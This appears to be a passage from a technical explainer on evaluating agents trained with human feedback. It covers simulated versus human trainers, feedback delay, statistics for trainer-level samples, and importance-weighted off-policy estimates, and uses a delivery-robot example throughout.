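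Assigning users to groups can go wrong when a group has very few members, because its reward function then fits their mistakes as well as their preferences. Kim and colleagues therefore let users outside the group slightly influence its reward function. In simulated running and walking tasks, their policies scored better on all three measures of overall welfare than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The researchers added the label noise themselves, so the tests do not show whether real people fall into such clear groups.

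Filtering out unlikely answers can undo this kind of care. The method of Cheng and colleagues reverses any answer to which its model gives a probability below one in a thousand. This corrects accidental answers, but if the answer came from one of the few customers who want gentle driving, the method records the opposite of what they asked for.

It is safer to weight people by how consistent their own answers are than by how often they agree with others. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on how robots should behave around people, chose 20 of its 1,800 scenarios at random and had every participant answer them again. Participants who answered more consistently count for more in the combined result, even if few others share their view.

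Weighting raters by their consistency gives extra weight to anyone who always presses the same button. It could also shift the average, because the PluriHarms results suggest that more consistent raters may lean in one direction.

Measuring consistency also does not show whether judges understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating how "helpful" an answer is. One person may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each may answer the same way every time. They would seem to have different preferences, even though they might agree completely about which answer is most informative. Training a separate policy for each of them would be a mistake, because the problem is the wording of the question. The evaluator can check for this by asking a few judges to explain their ratings, and can address it by replacing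 "helpful" with the specific quality that matters.

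## Simulated trainers as substitutes for people

Comparing two ways of training an agent takes a long time, because researchers need several runs of each method and every run needs a trainer. Many researchers therefore use a simulated trainer, a program that gives feedback in place of a person, usually by computing it from a known reward function.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests that use simulated trainers. They tested two training methods on four tasks with six kinds of simulated trainer and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 480 training runs. If every run used 2,000 comparisons and a person took four seconds over each, the comparisons would have taken people more than 1,000 hours. Some tasks used 10,000 comparisons or more.

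A simulated trainer also follows the same rules for every method, so no method benefits from a more patient trainer. The researchers know what the agent was meant to learn and can grade it with the reward function that produced the feedback. With real trainers, a low grade can mean that the agent learned badly or that the trainer wanted something the reward function leaves out.

These benefits depend on the assumptions that the trainer wants exactly what the reward function rewards, and that any mistakes follow a pattern written into the program. If a delivery robot's reward function is based only on speed, feedback from a trainer simulated from it will never call for gentler driving.

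### Feedback that arrives a step or two late

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated trainer some of the faults of a human one, including delayed feedback. They could switch the delay on and off while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a person.

Their agent learned to reach a goal in an 8 by 8 maze, starting five squares away. It lost 0.01 points per step and earned 1 point for arriving. The simulated trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal, measured along rows and columns, and −1 otherwise. In a second task, the agent drove a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid, first to a passenger and then to the passenger's destination.

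Feedback on an action arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step later with 0.6 and two steps later with 0.1. The learning algorithm did not have these probabilities and assigned one third to each delay. The simulated trainer also gave no feedback on some actions, and in one test it stopped responding after 30 episodes, as a person might before the agent has finished learning.

Arakawa and colleagues compared four learning methods:

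- DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learned the value Q(s, a) of each action from the task's reward and ignored the trainer.
- DQN with reward shaping added the trainer's feedback to the task's reward at the step when the feedback arrived.
- Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer and spread each response over the recent actions.
- DQN-TAMER, the new method, learned from the reward and the trainer separately.

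DQN-TAMER chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

where H is the predicted feedback and the two α values are weights. Both start at 1, and the algorithm multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps the trainer's weight is about 0.37, and after 50,000 it is below 0.01. The trainer therefore guides the agent's early exploration, and the task's reward decides the final policy.

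Arakawa and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each setting and took a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme results. Reward shaping beat plain DQN when feedback was immediate, but did only about as well as an agent with no trainer when feedback was late. They also write that late feedback can harm an agent that treats it as immediate, but in the maze results they describe, it only failed to help.

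A rough calculation shows why such a short delay matters. With these probabilities, 70 percent of the feedback is credited to a later action than the one it was for. Suppose an untrained agent moves closer to the goal on half of its steps, at random. Half of the misplaced feedback then has the wrong sign, so 35 percent of all feedback is wrong. Under the flip model, feedback with that error rate carries about 9 percent as much information as perfect feedback. Once the agent moves closer on 90 percent of its steps, about 13 percent of the feedback is wrong. A delay therefore does the most damage early in training, when the agent has the most to learn from a trainer.

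DQN-TAMER did best when feedback came late, was rare, or stopped after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER did particularly badly with rare feedback and stopped improving once feedback ended, since it had nothing else to learn from. But DQN-TAMER's robustness comes from the task's own reward, so in a task for which nobody can write a reward function, it has no Q term and reduces to Deep TAMER.

The simulation was also a mild test of what happens when the learner assumes the wrong delays. The assumed delays averaged one step and the true ones 0.8, and both ranged from 0 to 2 steps, so the learner's slightly wrong credit window still included the right action. The simulation did not test a trainer who takes four steps to respond, whose feedback would never be credited to the action it was for.

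The length of a delay measured in steps also depends on how often the agent acts. For an agent that acts every half-second, a two-step delay is one second, which is plausible. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, it is less than a tenth of a second, and no trainer is that fast. Arakawa and colleagues point out that a person's delay depends on their concentration and on how complex the situation is, but their program drew its delays at random, whatever the agent was doing. The program also ignored walls when it measured distance, so it would punish an agent for a detour it had to take.

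Arakawa and colleagues also tried the method with a real person. A small robot car had to cross a physical maze while a camera read the person's face. The system counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1, and it misread about 15 percent of expressions. The car learned to cross the maze, but they report no comparison with another method, so this demonstration leaves open whether the method's advantage in simulation carries over to people.

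### Six simulated teachers, none of them late

The trainers in *B-Pref* compare two clips of 25 or 50 steps, as people did in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. All six are variations on one formula, the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings:

P(first clip preferred) = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βB))

A = Σ γ^(H − t) × r_t

A and B are the weighted total rewards of the first and second clips. H is the number of steps in a clip, and r_t is the reward at step t. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the program picks the clip with the higher total. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β approaches infinity, its probability of picking the higher total approaches 1. When γ is below 1, later steps count for more than earlier ones.

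| Simulated teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Stochastic | Makes more errors on closer pairs | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Counts the end of a clip more than the beginning | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10 percent of its answers | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have low totals | Higher total below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Difference below a threshold |

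The myopic teacher gives more weight to later steps. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get 65 percent of the weight and the first 25 get 7 percent, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers scores almost as well as one that never stumbles.

The thresholds for skipping and for ties depend on how good the agent currently is:

threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × average return

T is the number of steps in an episode. With 50-step clips, 1,000-step episodes and an average return of 400, a typical clip earns 20 points and the threshold is 2. If the agent's average return doubles, the threshold rises to 4. A pair of clips that got a clear answer early in training may therefore count as a tie later, which loosely resembles how people's praise changes as an agent improves.

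Lee and colleagues tested two methods for learning from these answers. PrefPPO was their own version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the comparisons start, and recalculates the rewards of all the agent's past experience whenever the fitted reward function changes. They divided each agent's return by the return of an agent that had learned from the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the two agents did equally well.

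PEBBLE did better on most tasks, by a wide margin on the two with robot arms. Both methods worked fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Wrong answers did more harm than missing answers or ties. On a task with a four-legged robot, agents learned more from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties than from the oracle. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner between two nearly identical clips, and the reward function is then fitted to a difference that hardly exists. To allow for mistakes, the researchers also tried treating each answer as 95 percent certain instead of fully certain, but this barely helped.

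The stochastic teacher's error rate depends partly on the scale of the rewards. At β = 1, it picks the better of two clips 73 percent of the time if their total rewards differ by one point. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the difference becomes ten points and the teacher almost never errs, though the task has not changed. If a method fails with this teacher on one task and succeeds on another, the reason may therefore be only that the teacher made more errors on the first.

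Lee and colleagues changed one fault at a time. This shows the effect of each fault separately, but a real trainer may be forgetful, careless and undecided in the same session. They note that users of the benchmark could easily combine the faults.

None of the six teachers models delay, because the program computes each answer immediately from the true reward. Reaction delay matters little when a person judges recorded clips, but the other two delays matter a great deal. A person needs time to inspect a clip, while the program only adds up 50 numbers. A person may also have to wait for consequences, while the program has the reward for each step as soon as the step is over. The myopic teacher gives little weight to early events, but it doesn't model someone who is still missing information, like the customer who cannot yet know about the broken vase.

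A researcher could simulate delayed consequences by hiding part of the reward from the teacher. Suppose a fast delivery earns 10 points for speed but loses 20 when the customer finds the vase broken two days later, while a gentle delivery earns 6. The oracle compares −10 with 6 and picks the gentle delivery, but a teacher that cannot use the late penalty compares 10 with 6 and always picks the fast one. More comparisons would only make the agent more certain to drive fast.

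### Human and scripted answers to the same task

Researchers need to train the same agents on feedback from both simulated teachers and people to find out whether simulated teachers predict results with people. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preference Transformer* for three ways of fitting a reward function to comparisons between clips. The simplest gives each moment of a clip a reward that depends only on that moment. The second has a memory, so earlier events can affect later rewards. The third, their own Preference Transformer, also learns which moments matter most to the person comparing the clips.

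The human labels came from the researchers, who watched pairs of three-second clips. The scripted labels came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher task reward, like the oracle in *B-Pref*. Agents then learned from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, using rewards from each fitted function. The table shows average results over four datasets in each group. On the maze and movement tasks, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The robot-arm figures are success rates.

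| Tasks | Labels | Simple model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robot in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

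On hopping and walking, the model with memory ranked first with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer ranked first with human labels, by almost 13 points. A researcher who had tested only with scripted labels would have chosen the model with memory.

The reversal in the averages is less solid than it looks, because it comes from one of the four datasets, which mixes expert and mediocre hopping. With scripted labels on that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 and the model with memory scored 86, but both results varied widely over eight runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer has the higher average with scripted labels (93.8 against 85.5) as well as with human ones (88.6 against 81.8).

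Averages can also make scripted and human labels look more alike than they are. Preference Transformer averaged about 50 in the maze with either kind, but its scores on the two large-maze datasets differed in opposite directions, which nearly cancel. On one it scored 23 with scripted labels and 42 with human labels, and on the other it scored 45 with scripted labels and 20 with human labels.

Kim and colleagues also compared the human and scripted labels, and describe the rate of disagreement as quite high on every task. In one pair of clips, the program picked the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, and the human picked the other. The human's choice fit the instructions, which told labellers to mark down a robot that had fallen or flipped even if it had got further. The two sets of labels therefore followed different standards, and the researchers graded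 the agents by the program's standard, the task reward. They conclude that tests with scripted teachers can mislead, and call for a new benchmark. The labellers were experts who had designed the study, so the comparison does not show how far ordinary trainers would differ from the program.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Their method, DPPO, moves the policy towards the actions in preferred clips and away from those in rejected ones, without fitting a reward function. They compared it with two versions of Preference Transformer, one using IQL and the other CQL to learn from the fitted rewards.

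With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six movement datasets, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. Scripted labels therefore made the CQL version look worse than it was with people, whereas in the hopping and walking tasks of Kim and colleagues they made the simpler models look better. This means a researcher cannot correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount. DPPO had the best average with both kinds of labels, so scripted labels alone would have been enough to identify the best method here.

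The two studies are not independent, because An and colleagues reused the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published for the hopping and walking tasks. On the same four datasets, Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 83.7 in the original study and 70.2 when An and colleagues ran it. This 13.5-point gap between laboratories is nearly as large as the 14.6-point gap between scripted and human labels for the model with memory. Some of the apparent effect of the teacher may therefore come from differences between training runs or in the researchers' software.

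### A program that was too strict

A simulated trainer can also be worse than a person, even if it makes no mistakes by its own standard. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on a version of *Pac-Man* with a 5 by 5 grid, two pieces of food and one ghost. Ten volunteers each trained an agent five times. A run of 30,000 games took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the volunteers gave advice on about one step in a hundred, mostly near the beginning.

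The simulated trainer's advice came from a winning policy that ordinary reinforcement learning had found beforehand. Agents that learned from the volunteers nevertheless scored higher than those that learned from the simulated trainer. Yu and colleagues found that the simulated trainer's advice was clearly bad in a number of situations. It approved only the action that its own policy would take and disapproved of all others, including those from a different winning strategy. People sometimes moved towards the ghost to reach the food sooner, which the simulated trainer seldom recommended.

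This explanation is plausible, but Yu and colleagues did not test it with a program that approves every winning action. The timing of the advice may also have differed, since the program gave all its advice in an opening block of games, while the volunteers chose when to advise. The researchers also slowed the game down for the volunteers, which gave them time to think, so the result does not show how people would do at full speed.

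*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) compared human advisers with a program and found no difference between them. A simulated robot arm learned to sort six objects by shape and colour. An adviser told it what to do for the first 100 steps, and after that it learned on its own from the task's reward. The adviser was either one of 11 people aged 16 to 24 or an agent that had already learned the task.

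Over 300 episodes, the agents collected an average total reward of 607 with the program's advice, 590 with human advice and 370 with no advice. Moreira and colleagues report no significant difference between the program's advice and human advice (t = 0.85, p = 0.40).

The p-value fits a test with about 600 data points, which suggests that the researchers compared two sets of 300 episodes. Such a test treats successive episodes as independent and does not account for variation between trainers. With about ten agents on each side, a comparison by trainer would reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The three human-trained agents whose totals the researchers report individually scored 561, 604 and 630, a standard deviation of about 35. If the others varied as much, a difference of 45 points between people and the program could easily have gone unnoticed.

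The experiment still supports a modest conclusion, since a difference of 45 points would be small compared with the 220 points that human advice added. But the task made a difference unlikely, because the advice ran out within the first six episodes, leaving at least 294 in which the agents could catch up with each other, and people had as long as they liked to choose each piece of advice.

### Simulated users and experts in recent work

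Language models have made it possible to simulate trainers who talk. Researchers have rarely checked a simulated result on people and found that it held, but Liang and colleagues did so in a 2025 shopping experiment. The chatbot trained on simulated customers' hindsight also served real customers better than the chatbot it was compared with. The two chatbots differed greatly, however, so a rough simulation was enough to tell them apart.

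Work from 2026 relies on simulated people mainly where real ones are impractical. In an experiment by Zhu, Meger and Dudek, a program took over control of a simulated humanoid body. The program was equally skilful whether it took over early or late, whereas a person who took over late might also be less skilful. But the researchers chose the program's delays, so the experiment measures the harm done by a given delay, not how late real supervisors are.

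The 2026 method for sorting a robot's users into groups has a similar limit, because the researchers specified the label noise themselves. If real people's mistakes depend on the kind of behaviour they are judging, the method could produce different groups.

Replacing a trainer with a language model requires choices that a reward function does not, such as how to word the question to the model. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), that wording changed the trained agent's success rate by almost 14 points. Researchers who simulate trainers this way should repeat their experiments with several wordings and several models, because otherwise a result may depend on a phrase that no real trainer would read.

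### Which questions a simulation can settle

Simulations are good at isolating a cause. Arakawa and colleagues could attribute the loss of reward shaping's advantage to delay because they had changed nothing else. Simulations can also set error rates more precisely than anyone could by recruiting people. Yu and colleagues simulated trainers who are right exactly 50 or 51 percent of the time, in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. With random advice at every step, all four ways of using the advice did badly. At 51 percent, an agent using one of them did slightly better than an agent without advice.

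A simulation can also test whether a measurement method recovers a known value. Before estimating a person's delay from replayed recordings, an evaluator can try the method on a program that presses the keys exactly 0.8 seconds late and check that the estimate is 0.8. If the method gives the wrong answer even when all its assumptions are true, there is no reason to trust it with people. Evaluators can use the same kind of test on formulas that correct for flipped answers or for failures that have not surfaced yet.

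Using simulated trainers to evaluate learning methods requires more caution. A method can do much worse with a simulated trainer than with people, as the CQL version of Preference Transformer did. Success with a simulated trainer shows only that the method works when the simulation's assumptions hold.

A simulation can't show how late real trainers give feedback, how often they make mistakes, or whether they want the behaviour that the reward function rewards, because its designer has to specify these things in advance. It also doesn't show how trainers change over an hour or whether they find the work exhausting. Simulations are unreliable for comparing methods that perform similarly, since results with human and scripted labels can differ by 15 points or more for the same method.

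An evaluator can make a simulated trainer more realistic by first measuring how people train. Suppose 12 people each train the delivery robot for half an hour. They respond after 1.1 seconds on average, take longer at junctions, and contradict themselves on a tenth of repeated questions. The evaluator can build these delays and contradictions into a simulated trainer and check whether it produces agents like those the 12 people trained. If its agents learn much faster, the simulation leaves out something about how people train, and the evaluator should find out what before using it to choose between methods.

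## Estimating quality from a trial or from logged feedback

Studying how people train agents requires human trainers, but most studies of live feedback have had fewer than ten, often including the researchers themselves. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, paid them $20 a session, and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. Where a trial like this would be too slow or too dangerous, an evaluator can try to estimate a new policy's quality from feedback that people gave to an older one.

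### Fifty trainers, ten minutes each

Trainers in GUIDE give feedback by holding the mouse pointer over a window rather than pressing keys. The pointer's position gives a value between −1 and +1 for each of the agent's decisions. The agent adds this value to the task's own reward and learns from the sum with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to predict the trainer's values. After ten minutes the trainer stops, and this network supplies the feedback for another ten.

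The trial used three games. In Bowling, the reward is the number of pins the agent knocks down. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze, sees only the parts it has explored, and has 15 seconds to reach the treasure. It loses one point per step and earns ten for arriving. In Hide-and-Seek, the agent has to catch an opponent that flees according to fixed rules.

Zhang and colleagues kept the measurement separate from the training signal. Every minute or two, they saved a copy of the agent and tested it without human feedback in conditions it had not encountered in training. In the two maze games, the score was the share of 100 episodes in which the agent reached its target.

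The researchers ran the same tests on DDPG and on SAC, another standard algorithm, both trained on the task reward alone. They also tested a version of Deep TAMER adapted to these games, and DDPG with a detailed reward that experts had designed for the mazes. GUIDE uses DDPG, so its lead over plain DDPG shows how much the feedback helped.

In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than plain DDPG's, and averaged over all 50 trainers it beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same. GUIDE also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. In a 20-minute run, ten minutes of a person's attention therefore saved roughly ten minutes of computing. That isn't worthwhile in a simulated maze, but it could be very worthwhile for a robot that breaks things while it learns.

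### Weak points of the trial

GUIDE handles reaction delay by shifting all feedback earlier by a fixed amount, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these figures after preliminary experiments on themselves. They designed the system and knew the games, so the 50 recruits may well have reacted more slowly.

Trainers with faster reactions tended to produce better Hide-and-Seek agents, which suggests that the fixed shift mattered. Zhang and colleagues think the faster trainers did better because their feedback matched the agent's actions more closely. Slow reactions would have done less harm if the shift had been fitted to each trainer, so some of the apparent difference in skill may come from the fixed shift suiting some trainers better than others.

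The delay also affects the comparison with Deep TAMER, which in the mazes could credit feedback only to actions taken 0.2 to 1 second earlier. If people typically take about a second to respond, as assumed in GUIDE's shift, many responses would come too late for the right action to get credit. Deep TAMER's trainers gave discrete signals instead of hovering, which may take a different amount of time, so it is hard to say how much of the 40-point gap is due to the delay.

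In Bowling, each test of a saved agent was a single game of ten rolls. Luck largely cancels out in an average over 50 trainers, but it distorts results for individual trainers, such as the share whose agents reached various scores, which Zhang and colleagues report. If every agent averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 20 between games, about 16 percent would reach 120 in a single game, though none averaged that much. Luck also weakens measured correlations. If half the variance in single-game scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.6 between a trainer's ability and the agent's average score will appear as about 0.42.

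Before training, everyone took six short tests of perception and reasoning, such as reacting to a colour change, rotating shapes mentally and recognising a maze from a video. The paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between trainers' ranking on these tests and their agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001. This is impossible, because a Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1.

The correlation may be 0.7522, with the decimal point misplaced. The tests would then account for 57 percent of the variation in agents' performance. But with 50 trainers, a correlation that high would have a p-value far below one in a million, so 0.001 would have to be an upper limit. If 0.001 is the actual p-value, the correlation is about 0.45 and the tests account for 20 percent of the variation. The paper also relates the six tests to three games and a total, which makes 24 correlations. Even if none of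 the relationships were real, about one of the 24 would be significant at the 0.05 level.

Ji and Chen (2025) reused the feedback from these 50 people in *Pref-GUIDE*. They report that the Bowling sessions lasted five minutes, whereas Zhang and colleagues report ten, so any figure for quality per human minute in that game could be wrong by a factor of two.

Ji and Chen also found pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, to which the same trainer had given very different values. They take this as a sign that trainers' standards change. They may be right, but a wrong delay shift would produce the same pattern by attaching feedback to the wrong moments. They also compared such pairs closely for only one trainer, with eight pairs per game.

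### Counting trainers instead of episodes

An evaluator who wants to know how well a method works for the next person who uses it gets one observation from each trainer. If 50 trainers each teach an agent for ten minutes and each agent is tested for 100 episodes, the study has 5,000 episodes but only 50 observations. An agent's 100 episodes all reflect the same teaching, so if its trainer taught it badly, most of them will go badly. Running more test episodes makes each trainer's observation more precise without adding new ones.

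The within-trainer correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike the episodes of one trainer's agent are. At ρ = 0 they are as different as episodes from different trainers' agents, and at ρ = 1 they all have the same result. With k trainers and m episodes each, the number of independent episodes that would carry the same information is

k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, GUIDE's 5,000 episodes per maze game would be worth 5,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 240.

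| Trainers | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 249 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 463 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 862 |

With 50 trainers, no amount of testing gets past 250. Recruiting more people helps far more than running more episodes.

Ignoring the correlation makes results look much more certain than they are. At a success rate of 50 percent, the margin of error would appear to be about 1.4 points instead of 6.3. An evaluator who compared two equally good methods this way, with 50 different trainers for each, would find a significant difference about two times in three. The simplest remedy is to calculate one success rate per agent and treat the 50 rates as the data.

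The same rule applies to agents that learn without a trainer, where each training run is one observation. Zhang and colleagues compared how thoroughly agents from 15 trainers and DDPG agents from five runs explored the maze. In the example above, agents' success rates vary by about 23 points between trainers. If they vary as much between runs without trainers, a trial with 50 trainers and five such runs could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points. With 200 runs, the trial could detect a difference of about 10 points without recruiting more trainers.

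Ji and Chen combined feedback from 50 trainers. They turned each trainer's values into comparisons between moments within the same five seconds, when the trainer's standard had little time to shift, and fitted a separate reward model to each trainer's comparisons. The 50 models then voted on which of two moments was better, and the agents learned from the votes. These agents did better than GUIDE's in all three games. In the mazes they also did better than agents trained on the experts' reward, which Zhang and colleagues had regarded as an approximate upper limit.

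But once the models vote, every agent depends on the same panel of 50 people, so the spread between agents no longer measures how much the result would change with 50 other people. To find out, the researchers could divide the trainers into five panels of ten and compare them, though this would test a weaker version of the method because each panel would be smaller.

### A trial for the delivery robot

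Suppose a company wants to know whether live feedback improves its delivery robot. It recruits 50 trainers, who each teach a copy of the robot in a simulated town for 40 minutes. The company then tests the copies on real streets.

Before training, each person watches the robot and gives feedback for ten minutes, then spends another ten minutes marking on a recording what each response referred to. The company then shifts that person's feedback back by their typical delay. This takes 20 minutes per trainer, and the accuracy of the marks depends on the trainer's memory. If the company skipped this step, it would be testing how closely people's reaction times matched its engineers' as well as how well they taught.

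For every copy that people train, another copy starts from the same policy and practises for the same time, but receives only the automatic reward for punctual arrival. Without this second group, improvement from practice would look like the result of teaching. Running the second group takes extra computing time.

A third group of copies is useful if the robot adds feedback to its reward, as GUIDE does. Trainers mostly give positive values, and a steady +0.6 would cut a penalty of one point per step to 0.4, giving the robot less reason to hurry. This could change its behaviour even if the feedback carried no information. To test this, the company can train the third group on feedback that a trainer recorded for a different robot. If this group improves as much as the properly trained copies, the trainers' judgements did not cause the improvement. The company can compare this group by automatic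 score alone, so it needs no extra judges.

The company tests the final copy from each run, even if an earlier version looked better, because picking the best version would reward lucky runs. Every copy makes ten deliveries to the same ten addresses with no feedback. Attendants follow on foot, ready to stop the robot, and every stop counts as a failure. The attendants must not know which group a robot belongs to.

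Judges who took no part in the training then watch the recordings in random order, also without knowing the groups. Trainers would judge a robot against its earlier behaviour and overlook the same faults they overlooked during training. Two people judge each delivery, so the company can compute kappa, the agreement beyond chance. Each judge sees one delivery in ten a second time, several days later. The company can then separate random error from differences in standards by comparing how often judges contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other.

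A month later the same judges learn what happened to each parcel and rate the delivery again, with their first rating kept on file. The wait has to be the same length for every delivery, because a robot looks better than it is until complaints about it arrive. The main drawback is the month's delay. Some customers will never reply, and the company should count them separately in each group, since a difference in reply rates could bias the comparison.

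| Where people's time goes | Hours |
|---|---|
| 50 trainers, one hour each including the delay measurement | 50 |
| Attendants for 1,000 test deliveries of 20 minutes | 333 |
| Two judges per delivery, at double speed | 333 |
| Repeat showings of one delivery in ten | 33 |
| Second ratings after a month, two minutes each | 67 |

Training takes about a sixteenth of the 816 total hours. If the ratings of one robot's deliveries have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the company could test each copy on five deliveries instead of ten, which would save 383 hours but lose about a fifth of the information.

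The final step is to plot quality against human minutes, including the time people spend watching. Zhang and colleagues plotted it against total training time, so the ten minutes in which a network replaced the trainer look the same as the trainer's own ten minutes. On a plot of human minutes, the network's contribution would appear as a vertical jump at ten minutes. To draw the curve, the company has to test copies saved after, say, 10, 20 and 40 minutes of teaching. Judging them all would triple the judges' work on the trained group, so it may be better to score the earlier copies automatically and use judges only for the last ones.

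### Reusing records of an older policy

A trial needs somebody to run the new policy, and an evaluator may want a rough idea of its quality before it goes anywhere near the public. Off-policy evaluation produces an estimate from episodes that people have already rated under an older policy. The simplest method is importance weighting. It counts a recorded episode more if the new policy would be more likely to act that way, and less if it would be less likely:

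w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) ÷ π_old(a_T|s_T)]

estimate = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ N

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation s, T is the number of steps in the episode, N is the number of recorded episodes, and G is an episode's return or rating.

Suppose the customer was out for 100 deliveries. The old robot left 80 percent of the parcels in the porch, and the new one would leave 20 percent there.

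| Choice | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Recorded deliveries | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porch | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 80 | 6 |
| Neighbour | 20% | 80% | 4 | 20 | 8 |

The average recorded rating is 6.4. The weighted estimate is (80 × 0.25 × 6 + 20 × 4 × 8) ÷ 100 = 7.6, which is the average rating the new policy should get if customers react to it as they did to the old one.

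The method cannot estimate the value of actions that the old policy never took. Some of the agents described earlier always choose the same action in the same situation, so their records are almost useless for this purpose. A company that expects to need such estimates can have its robot occasionally choose at random, though this will make some deliveries worse.

The records also have to contain whatever the old policy based its choices on. Suppose the old robot left parcels with a neighbour only when its camera showed rain, and nobody saved the pictures. The ratings for those deliveries would then all come from wet days, and the records would not show how customers feel about collecting a parcel next door when it is dry.

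Even with complete records, flaws in the ratings carry over into the estimate. If customers rated deliveries before opening the box, the weighted average predicts how they would rate the new robot's deliveries before opening the box. The method also assumes that an episode would get the same rating whichever policy produced it, which is false when trainers judge an agent against its past behaviour.

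### Why long episodes defeat the weights

The weight is a product with one factor for each step, so it can grow or shrink quickly. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,300. Among 1,000 recorded episodes, one with that weight and a rating of 8 would add more than 26 points to the estimate on a ten-point scale.

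Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first 75 percent of the time. The factor is 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so an episode with ten of each has a weight of only 0.06. The weights still average 1, but that average depends on rare episodes with enormous weights, which may never appear in the records. Here, 1,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps give about as much information as 12 episodes produced by the new policy. With 100 steps, matching a single episode from the new policy would take about five billion recorded ones.

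An evaluator can prevent impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_N)

This version's estimate always stays within the range of the recorded ratings, but it has a small bias. Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023) use it in *HOPE* to estimate the effects of tutoring and of treatment for sepsis. They chose it for its simplicity, and note that its lower variance may reduce the error by more than the bias increases it. Dividing by the sum adds no information, though. If one episode has most of the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's rating.

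Before trusting the result, an evaluator can compute (w₁ + … + w_N)² ÷ (w₁² + … + w_N²), which is roughly the number of episodes the estimate effectively uses. If this number is only 12 for 1,000 records, the evaluator needs a different method or a new policy closer to the old one.

Another improvement is to weight each step's reward separately. Later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, so the reward at step 3 is weighted by only the first three factors. If each of the 20 steps in the example earned the same reward, this would cut the variance of the estimate to about a tenth. But the method requires a reward for every step, and people often give only one rating at the end.

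### Splitting a late rating into steps

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), Gao, Gao and colleagues work out a reward for each step from the final rating, then pass these rewards to an ordinary off-policy estimator. They point out that the comparisons used to train chatbots don't help with surgery, because a patient can't undergo the same operation several times and rank the experiences.

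The first requirement is that the step rewards add up to the rating:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … = G

Countless sets of rewards satisfy this, so the method also requires that similar situations get similar rewards. A neural network compresses each situation, together with what led up to it, into a short list of numbers, and situations with similar lists count as neighbours. The method then pulls each step's reward towards (1 − γ) × G for the episodes its neighbours came from, which is the constant reward that would add up to G, after discounting, over an endless episode. A step whose neighbours mostly come from highly rated episodes therefore gets a high reward.

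Three two-step deliveries show why this can work (with γ = 1 for simplicity):

| Route | Kerb | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | Hard | 2 |
| Main road | Gentle | 8 |
| Side street | Gentle | 8 |

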